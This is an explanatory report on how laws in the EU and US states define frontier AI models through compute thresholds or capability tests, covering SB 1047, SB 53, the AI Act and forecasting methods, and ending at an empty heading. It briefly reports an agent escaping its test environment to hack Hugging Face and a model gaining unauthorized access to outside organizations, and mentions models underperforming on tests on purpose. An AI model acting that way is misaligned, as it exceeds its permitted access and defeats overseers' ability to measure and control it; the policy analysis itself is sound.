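# What a capability measure needs before a law can rely on it

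## What is a legal trigger, and why do laws count training compute?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois passed laws that put special duties on the companies that build such models. The lawmakers were concerned about severe harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, defines catastrophic risk partly as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A dangerous capability is an ability, such as helping with weapons or hacking autonomously, that could contribute to severe harm.

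Each of these laws, however, sets its main threshold by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, so the duties can begin before anyone has found a dangerous capability. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

California Governor Gavin Newsom asked in 2024, around the time he vetoed an earlier state bill, whether a threshold should rest on the cost and number of computations or on "the system's actual risks". Many people share his doubt about compute and would rather use a capability metric, which is a number or a pass/fail result showing what a model can do on defined tasks. Whether such a metric could replace compute depends on what the law needs the measure for and how well compute has worked.

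### What a trigger does

A legal trigger is a fact about a model or company that makes a legal duty apply. For AI, a trigger has to pick out models before anyone knows which ones are harmful, because the duty is often to find that out. Developers also need to be able to determine in advance whether the duty applies. A company planning a training run for next spring needs to know now whether it will have to notify a regulator and run safety tests, since it must hire people and set aside time for both.

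A crude measure is tolerable when a trigger imposes a light duty, but very hard to justify when it imposes a heavy one. Suppose a trigger wrongly covers a harmless model. If the company only has to notify the regulator, publish a safety policy or run some tests, it loses some weeks of staff time, and any tests may expose the mistake. If it has to withhold the model from release, it loses a product and will probably go to court, where the regulator must defend the number.

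In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the most developed defence of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler draw the same boundary. They want compute to serve as an initial filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, and the results of that scrutiny to determine what the developer must do about the risk. They accept precautionary restrictions based on compute alone, but only if the regulator can lift them once they prove unnecessary.

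### The lines now in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold, with reporting duties for models trained using more than 10^26 operations. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had crossed that threshold at the time. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but the number remains in state law.

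California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold and keeps its strictest rules for "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally used compute to determine who counted as a large developer, but an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, uses the same two numbers. Its one new duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, is that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would write California's definition into federal law.

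The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold has these capabilities. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning it holds unless the affected party proves otherwise, so a company can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these rules.

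| Law | Compute line | Revenue condition for the strictest duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | In force; Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Above $500 million a year | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Above $500 million a year | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Above $500 million a year | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |

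The state duties are mostly light. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes them as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU requires more, and its threshold is ten times lower. A company must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

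The Commission can change the EU threshold on its own through a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation), and it has been under pressure to do so for more than a year. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to spare local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. An internal Commission note put a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI after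 training, still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute is easy to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give a worked case. One Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so a week at full speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20. At that rate 10^25 operations take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 10,000 chips running for a little over five weeks, and 10^26 takes ten times as much. (Real chips run below full speed, so the true figures are higher.)

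A second method starts from the model instead of the hardware. For the commonest designs, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that companies report both calculations so that a regulator can look for mismatches.

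The count is also available before the model can be tested. Erben and colleagues think that a developer typically knows a few weeks before the main training run whether a model will pass the threshold.

Training compute is also linked to ability. Scaling laws are measured relationships between training compute and a model's error in predicting data. As developers add compute, together with parameters and data, the error falls smoothly. Practical abilities also improve, but in jumps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model whose small versions scored close to zero on arithmetic before performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. So even when the link was strongest, compute was a useful guide to general ability but did not reliably predict when a particular skill would appear.

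More compute also costs more money. A training run near these thresholds costs many millions of dollars, so the law doesn't reach universities or most startups.

The evidence is weaker for the last advantage that defenders cite, that outsiders can check the count. A cloud company that rents out chips can in principle see how long they ran without seeing the model itself, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes rely on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them. The public knows even less. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that the leading companies do not publish the compute behind their models, and that for almost every leading model of the past year outside researchers cannot produce even a rough estimate.

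### Why the count is failing

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms help as much as doubling the compute budget every nine months, a factor of 16 over three years. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold.

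*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 critique from Hyperdimensional, mainly argues that companies already want to cut the cost of compute, and a legal threshold based on compute gives them another reason to use less of it. It contrasts this with laws that sort companies by size, such as US banking law, under which most companies still want to grow past the threshold.

A developer can also use distillation to reproduce much of the behaviour of someone else's model with a fraction of the compute. Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. New York's original text covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision.

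The most serious problem is that much of a model's ability now comes from computation after training. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, work through a problem at length before answering, and they do better with more computation per question. Ansari describes a case in which an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons longer or tries many answers. The figures are illustrative, not experimental, but they show how a model could have the ability and still fall far below a training-compute threshold. None of the thresholds Ansari surveys imposes any duty based on the computation used to answer questions.

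Software called a scaffold, which gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, can also turn a modest model into a capable agent. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute, while fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) usually adds about 1% to the compute count. They concluded in 2024 that regulators should ignore computation used after the main run because it was too small to matter and awkward to measure. The EU instead counts all computation meant to improve the model before release. Since 2024, developers have put far more computation into reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the reliance on main-run compute as a good example of a proxy gone wrong, both for that reason and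 because models now use more computation to answer.

Heim also co-authored the 2025 study for the Commission, which states that the correlation between main-run compute and capability has weakened but that compute is still the best proxy available before release.

### How many models cross the lines

Lawmakers meant these thresholds to pick out a handful of models. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not rule out. Of the 33, only xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had numerical estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI marks the Claude Opus 4 estimate as speculative.

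The number of models above compute thresholds is expected to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extends past trends in spending, chip prices and model releases, and projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its projections range from about 10 models in the cautious scenario to about 80 in the aggressive one; for 2030, they range from 61 to 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they advise the EU to move to 10^26.

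All these counts rest on weak data. Epoch AI considers its "speculative" estimates accurate to within a factor of 30 in either direction, but the European and American thresholds are only a factor of 10 apart, so such an estimate often cannot show whether a model is above or below a threshold. Where a developer gives too little detail, Epoch AI sometimes infers the compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that researchers use to compare models. Part of the public record of who has passed a compute threshold therefore already depends on measurements of capability. When Epoch AI tested this method on models of known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the group does not use it for reasoning models.

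Raising the compute thresholds would shorten the list of models, which would help a regulator with limited staff. But more efficient training is a reason to lower them, because models can now reach the same ability with less compute, and higher thresholds would miss more of these models. A legislature that changes a threshold therefore has to decide whether it wants to watch the few largest models or every model with a given ability.

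### What a replacement would have to offer

The critics are right that compute is a poor measure of danger, but its more careful defenders never offered it as one. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued in 2024 that compute should determine whose models are tested, and the test results should determine whom to restrict. Its best argument is that a law based directly on dangerous capabilities would require long and expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that plainly pose no risk, and that startups would suffer most. The Center for Data Innovation instead wants Congress to direct a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to write a definition based on capabilities and keep it current. Supporters of that proposal have to answer the cost objection. The efficiency figures are just as much of a problem for defenders of compute thresholds,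 because capable models that fall below the threshold would never be tested.

Heim and Koessler agreed that capability tests track risk better than compute does. They ruled them out as a first filter, "at least currently", because such tests were too hard to run and came too late. That was a judgement about the tests of 2024, and models and tests have both changed a great deal since. A score that researchers use to rank models can be rough and still be useful. A legal trigger has to give a yes or a no that stands up against a company with money at stake, and a capability metric in that role would face these questions:

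1. Can anyone get the result before the duty has to begin, and at the latest before release?
2. How hard must the tester try? Elicitation is the work a tester does to bring out the best performance a model can give, and the same model can score very differently with a better scaffold or more attempts. Without a fixed standard of effort, the line has no fixed place.
3. Would two competent testers, working separately, put the model on the same side of the line?
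4. Can the developer, or the model itself, hold the score down? Cutting compute to stay below a line generally costs a developer some performance. Answering test questions badly on purpose need not cost anything.
5. Does a higher score mean more danger outside the test?
6. Will the line still mean the same thing in three years, when models are better and their developers know the test well?
7. Can a company learn what the law demands of it without also learning the answers to the test?
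8. If the company sues, can the regulator explain to a judge why the line is where it is and why this model is over it?

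## How have lawmakers tried to define models by what they can do?

AI law has referred to models' capabilities for as long as it has used compute thresholds. Executive Order 14110 contained both, and lawmakers in California, Brussels and Washington have since tried other combinations of the two. The exact wording determines what a developer would have to measure to find out whether the law applies to it.

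### Executive Order 14110 (2023)

The order put reporting duties on companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper comparing the early definitions, quotes the order's definition. The model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in many contexts. It also had to show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

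In the weapons example, a developer would have needed to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it, and then decide whether the difference was substantial. It would have had to repeat this for modified versions of the model, because the definition included models that could easily be modified to gain the dangerous ability. It would also have had to test with the safeguards off, because a model was covered even if its safeguards kept users from that ability. The order set no score for "high" and no limit on how much modification was still "easy".

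A company could learn whether it had to report without doing any of this, by counting the operations used to train its model. The order told the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them current. Until Commerce did so, a model was reportable if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data. The biology threshold is the closest the order came to expressing danger as a number, since it made those models reportable at a thousandth of the usual compute.

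### California's SB 1047 (2024)

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 used capability to extend a compute threshold. It covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computation that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" than a model trained with that much computation in 2024, judged by benchmarks commonly used for leading models. The drafters wanted to include later models that reached the same performance with less computation. At the rate of efficiency gains cited earlier, a model trained in 2027 with about 6 × 10^24 operations would have been covered.

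Because the clause was based on a reasonable expectation, a developer could have applied it before starting a training run. But the developer would have had no existing model to compare with. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the most capable models of the time had used at most 5 × 10^25 operations, half the reference amount. A developer in 2024 would therefore have had to estimate how a model that did not yet exist would score on benchmarks the bill did not name, and then whether its own model would do as well. Two careful companies could easily have reached different answers.

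The standard was also fixed at the 2024 level. As training became more efficient, the clause would have covered more models every year, and at the same rate of improvement it would have reached models trained with about 4 × 10^23 operations by 2030. This would suit a lawmaker who thinks the abilities of a 2024 frontier model are dangerous, but not one who mainly wants to watch the newest and least understood models.

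After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly amended it repeatedly and removed the capability clause. The final version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, with the developer calculating the cost from market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuned versions of covered models had lower thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the dollar thresholds.

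Replacing the capability clause with a cost floor reversed the effect of the second test. The clause had extended the bill to models below the compute threshold, whereas the floor could only exclude models above it. In 2024 the floor excluded nothing, because a run of 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million. But as computing got cheaper, the law would have stopped covering models that cost less than that to train, however capable they were. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and California later enacted SB 53, which defines a frontier model by compute alone.

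### The EU AI Act (2024)

The EU AI Act formally classifies models by capability and uses compute only as evidence of it. Under Article 51 of the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The 10^25 FLOP compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets this standard. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the figure as an initial threshold that benchmarks should supplement.

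People debating compute tend to overlook that European law already has a capability trigger. Article 52 obliges a company to notify the Commission within two weeks once its model has high-impact capabilities, or once the company knows that it will. On that wording, a company that trained a model with 5 × 10^24 operations and found it as capable as the best in the world would have to notify the Commission, even though the model was below the compute threshold.

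A company would probably struggle to apply this definition, because the Act specifies no benchmark or score. It also leaves open how many models count as "the most advanced", which could mean the top three or everything the leading companies released in the past year. Unlike SB 1047's definition, this one is relative, so the threshold rises as the best models improve, and a model can fall below it without becoming less capable. That keeps the list of covered models short, but it is poorly suited to dangers that depend on a fixed level of capability, since a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after better models appear.

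The Commission's own shorthand shows which part of the rule does the work. Its *General FAQ* calls the capability test the "compute threshold condition".

There is a second route. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
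- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmarks and capability evaluations, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, presumed once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

Only the fifth criterion directly concerns what a model can do, and the only one with a numerical threshold concerns customers. The annex does not specify how to weigh the criteria, so a developer whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could run every well-known benchmark and still not know how the criteria would apply to that model.

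A company could also use capability evidence to get its model out of the category. When it notifies the Commission, it may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Mediocre benchmark results would be obvious evidence to cite, since Recital 111 attributes systemic risk to particularly high capabilities. But the company bears the burden of proof, and there is no official set of tests it can use to meet that burden. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the category. If the Commission has designated a model, the company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

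No designation or rebuttal appears to have become public by early December 2026. A company could have submitted a rebuttal privately, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the category but not the arguments that companies submit. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document that moved the designation criteria down the Commission's agenda for the year, while procedural rules for general-purpose models were among the priorities. Enforcement may force the Commission to address the criteria. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

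### A formula for "high-impact capabilities"

The most concrete attempt to fill the gap is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that turns Article 3(64) into a calculation. The study does not represent the Commission's position, and it leaves open whether its method is suitable for classifying models under the Act.

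They start from a table of benchmark scores for more than 30 models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a statistical technique called principal component analysis can find the weighted sum of scores that captures most of the difference between models. The authors treat that sum as a measure of general capability. Their worked version uses four public benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across many subjects), GPQA-diamond (hard questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes), MATH-level-5 (difficult mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). With the four results written as fractions between 0 and 1, and called P, G, M and H in that order, the formula is:

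Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

The regulator then picks a reference model it considers borderline and uses that model's score as the threshold. The paper uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, which puts the threshold at 0.99.

They use inexpensive early tests to spare weaker models the full set. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro takes no further tests. The next step applies cut-offs of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. Only models that pass both steps take the remaining benchmarks, which would include two more expensive ones for software and machine-learning work.

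The exits and the formula can disagree. Suppose a model scores 64% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on GPQA-diamond, 80% on MATH-level-5 and 90% on HumanEval:

1.66 + 1.64 + 1.84 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 1.67

That is well above 0.99, yet the model drops out at the first step because 64 is less than 65. The paper describes its percentages as illustrative, and a regulator could lower them. But a company whose model is strong in mathematics and weaker in general knowledge would have good reason to look for such a gap.

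The proposal specifies which four benchmarks a developer should run, how to prompt the model, and that scores on three of the benchmarks should be averaged over three runs. It suggests that a regulator use a smaller sample of any benchmark that would cost more than about $1,000 or take one skilled person more than three days. But it leaves the choice of reference model, and so the hard decision of where to set the threshold, to the regulator as a matter of law, policy and risk. It also recommends revising the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, so the threshold could change twice while a company is preparing a model for release. None of the four benchmarks tests specifically for weapons or hacking skills. A high score would show that a model is among the most capable, which is the test in Article 3(64), but would indicate little about the harm it could do.

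### The FRONTIER Act (2026)

The newest of these texts, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no capability wording in its definition. The bill, H.R. 9925 in the US House of Representatives, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to committee that day and no further action as of September.

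Developers with more revenue and AI spending would have heavier duties. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion over the same period, and it would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor. The sponsors' June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, used only revenue, with thresholds at $50 million and $500 million. Within seven weeks, the sponsors changed these financial criteria but kept the same compute figure.

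A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation but not lower them. The bill requires this official to set each threshold where it best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. But if better algorithms let a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations do what once took 10^26, the threshold would have to fall to capture the risk, and only Congress could lower it.

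*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes an earlier case in which adjusting a number was not enough. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. The Clinton administration had to raise the figure repeatedly as ordinary computers caught up, and eventually the measure itself became obsolete, leaving the controls largely ineffective for several years. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official who concluded that compute had also become obsolete could not switch to another measure. Executive Order 14110 allowed Commerce to do so, and the European Commission can add benchmarks through a delegated act.

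The bill uses numerical criteria to determine who is covered, then considers capability. Large developers would have to publish a framework with thresholds for judging whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". They would set those thresholds themselves, subject to minimum requirements from the Under Secretary. The bill's strongest power also depends on evidence about the particular model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. This is close to Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute to select models for closer scrutiny, then use that scrutiny to determine the restrictions.

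### Why the numbers keep winning

| Text | Capability wording in the definition | What a developer would check first |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | High performance at dangerous tasks | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological data |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | As good as a 10^26 model of 2024 | 10^26 operations, then expected benchmark results |
| SB 1047, final version | None | 10^26 operations and $100 million |
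| EU AI Act | Level with the most advanced models | 10^25 FLOP |
| FRONTIER Act | None | 10^26 operations, then spending and revenue |

All five definitions contain a compute figure, and three also mention capability. Two of those three come from American texts, neither of which is in force. One was a draft that never became law, and President Trump revoked the other.

Political pressure explains part of this, at least in California, but the way the laws are drafted explains more. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that a statute should describe capability broadly and leave precise criteria to regulations that an agency can update. The executive order and the AI Act both follow this approach, and both include a compute figure to use in the meantime. That figure removes the urgency of defining capability. The Commission can run its regime using the 10^25 figure without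 ever deciding what "most advanced" means, and companies have little reason to press for a definition that might bring more of their models under the rules.

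## Can a capability be measured before a legal duty has to begin?

A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance, but it cannot measure a capability until there is a version of the model to test. That delay matters for some duties but not others. Protection against theft has to be in place while the model is still training, but a decision about release can wait for a test that finishes the week before.

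### The stages of a model's life

Developers start with plans and small experiments. The main training run, called pre-training, then produces a base model that has learned from a great deal of text but follows instructions poorly. During the run, developers save intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. The developer's staff usually get the model first, sometimes long before anyone else. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its public release, as Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025).

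| Stage | Training compute | Capability | Duties it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Estimate | Forecast only | Notifying the regulator, planning tests and security |
| Main training run | Running count | Rough tests on checkpoints | Protecting the model from theft, early warnings |
| Post-training | Nearly final | Most tests, on a changing model | Full testing, building safeguards |
| Internal use | Final for this version | Full tests, plus experience of real work | Limits on what staff let the model do, incident reports |
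| Limited release | Same | Tests by outsiders | Conditions on wider release |
| Public release | Same, until further training | Whatever users discover | Retesting, incident reports, withdrawal |

EU law already imposes a duty at the planning stage. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission asks a company to estimate its total training compute before the main run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company has two weeks from that point to notify the Commission. If it is below, the company has to keep tracking its compute.

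The guidelines also interpret the notification duty more narrowly than the wording of Article 52 suggests. Until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, they recognize only compute-based triggers. A company whose model matched the best in the world while staying below the compute threshold would have to assess and reduce the model's risks, but on this interpretation it would not have to notify anyone. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree.

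### Does EU law reach a model before release?

A company cannot test the finished model until internal use begins, and by then the model can already do harm. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office asked both companies for information, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as early as December.

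Some lawyers argue that the Act does not reach such cases. Article 2(8) exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an escape from a closed test is hard to classify as either exempt testing or real-world testing. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). That makes its powers over unreleased models hard to interpret.

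The Commission says the duties run from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. It also told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty".

Pistillo, writing for the testing organization Apollo Research, gives the fullest argument for the Commission's side:

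1. Article 2(8) covers only what happens before a model or system goes into service.
2. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union".
3. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service.

The exemption would therefore end when staff start using the model. Pistillo still calls the question open. The second step is also weaker for a model that only staff in California use. Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and the Act does not define the boundary between scientific research and product development.

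Reading the exemption to cover everything before release is hard to reconcile with Article 52, which can require notification before training is complete. But this argument is strongest for models that a company intends to sell, and much weaker for one that it keeps for itself, perhaps to help build the next model. California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Any capability trigger would also need to cover internal use explicitly, because a trigger tied to release would not apply during the months when only the developer has the model.

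### Testing unfinished versions

The simplest way to get an early result is to test checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Developers already do this. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that researchers repeatedly run the same benchmarks during development to compare versions. A law could require a short set of tests at fixed points in training at little extra cost.

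Testing a checkpoint would be much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. There is good reason to start the strictest duties at once if a checkpoint can already carry out a serious cyberattack, but a failure may only mean that it cannot yet use tools or follow a long plan. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research showing that post-training often brings out latent abilities, so that models trained with similar compute differ widely. Slow tests are also impractical at this stage, because a newer checkpoint could easily replace the one being assessed before a trial measuring uplift with human volunteers is finished.

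### Forecasting from smaller models

A developer can also forecast a large model's capabilities by measuring how performance changes with scale in small models and extending the trend. Such trends are more reliable for a model's error in predicting text than for its performance on particular tasks, which a capability trigger would measure. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Changes to the experiment that looked harmless could completely alter the trend, so a company that wanted a low forecast could look for a set-up that produced one.

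Newer methods forecast more accurately. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the past accuracy and prediction errors of model checkpoints to forecast later accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard scaling-law method. All the training data came from openly released models, so nobody can assume the same precision for a leading company's next model, which may be larger and trained differently.

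*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes how models that predict text equally well tend to have the same abilities, even when those abilities were hard to foresee. This might help a developer estimate a half-trained model's abilities by comparing it with older models, although post-training would still add an unknown amount.

### Forecasting from general scores and dates

Other methods start from a model's general capability. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six of them on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and checking it on newer ones. The best method first predicted a general capability score from the release date, then predicted benchmark results from that score. Its typical error for leading models was about 8 percentage points. Starting from compute instead of the release date gave an error of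 10.5 points. Some of the test periods were only two months long.

Suppose the legal threshold were a score of 60% on some benchmark. An error of 8 points would hardly matter for a model forecast to score 30%, but it would make a forecast of 55% nearly useless for deciding which side of the threshold the model was on.

Forecasts of when models will reach a given level are even vaguer. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Their method also predicts only the best performance anywhere in the world on a given date. Two companies planning to release models on the same day would get the same forecast, even if one had spent a hundred times as much as the other.

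Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict the scores of a particular model, but only after someone has run a few tests on it. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two underlying factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. They then took 27 models and predicted each one's results using only models released earlier, plus a few of its own scores:

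| Known scores for the new model | Median error, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the calculation counts each known score as a perfect prediction. A model needed only 21 scores to qualify for the study, so when ten were already known, almost half of the "predictions" for that model could be correct automatically. The method is still a low-effort way to decide which tests to run next.

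All these forecasts share a weakness because they are based on past data. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested a method in which AI judges compare two models' answers to benchmarks that have become too easy for scores to separate the models. The method predicted coding and hacking ability especially well, though the hacking results go back only to late 2025. But judges that predated reasoning models underestimated them. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low for the same reason. A forecast is most likely to miss a dangerous model just after developers find a new way to improve models, which is when a regulator most needs the warning.

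A forecast is good enough to trigger a duty to test. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes this arrangement for uplift. Researchers would use past human trials to work out how much each benchmark contributes to harmful uplift, then estimate the uplift of a new version from its scores:

Uplift ≈ β₁ × (benchmark 1) + β₂ × (benchmark 2) + … + βₙ × (benchmark n)

Under the proposal, a new human trial would be run only as a spot check or when the estimate crossed a set threshold. The proposal is meant for minor updates to known models, where extrapolation is safest.

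EU practice already gives forecasts a role, but as evidence for lifting duties rather than triggering them. A company can submit forecast benchmark results to rebut the presumption about its model. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the results, so an optimistic forecast doesn't delay them. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts later change substantially, the company has to notify the Commission again.

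### Acting on an expected capability

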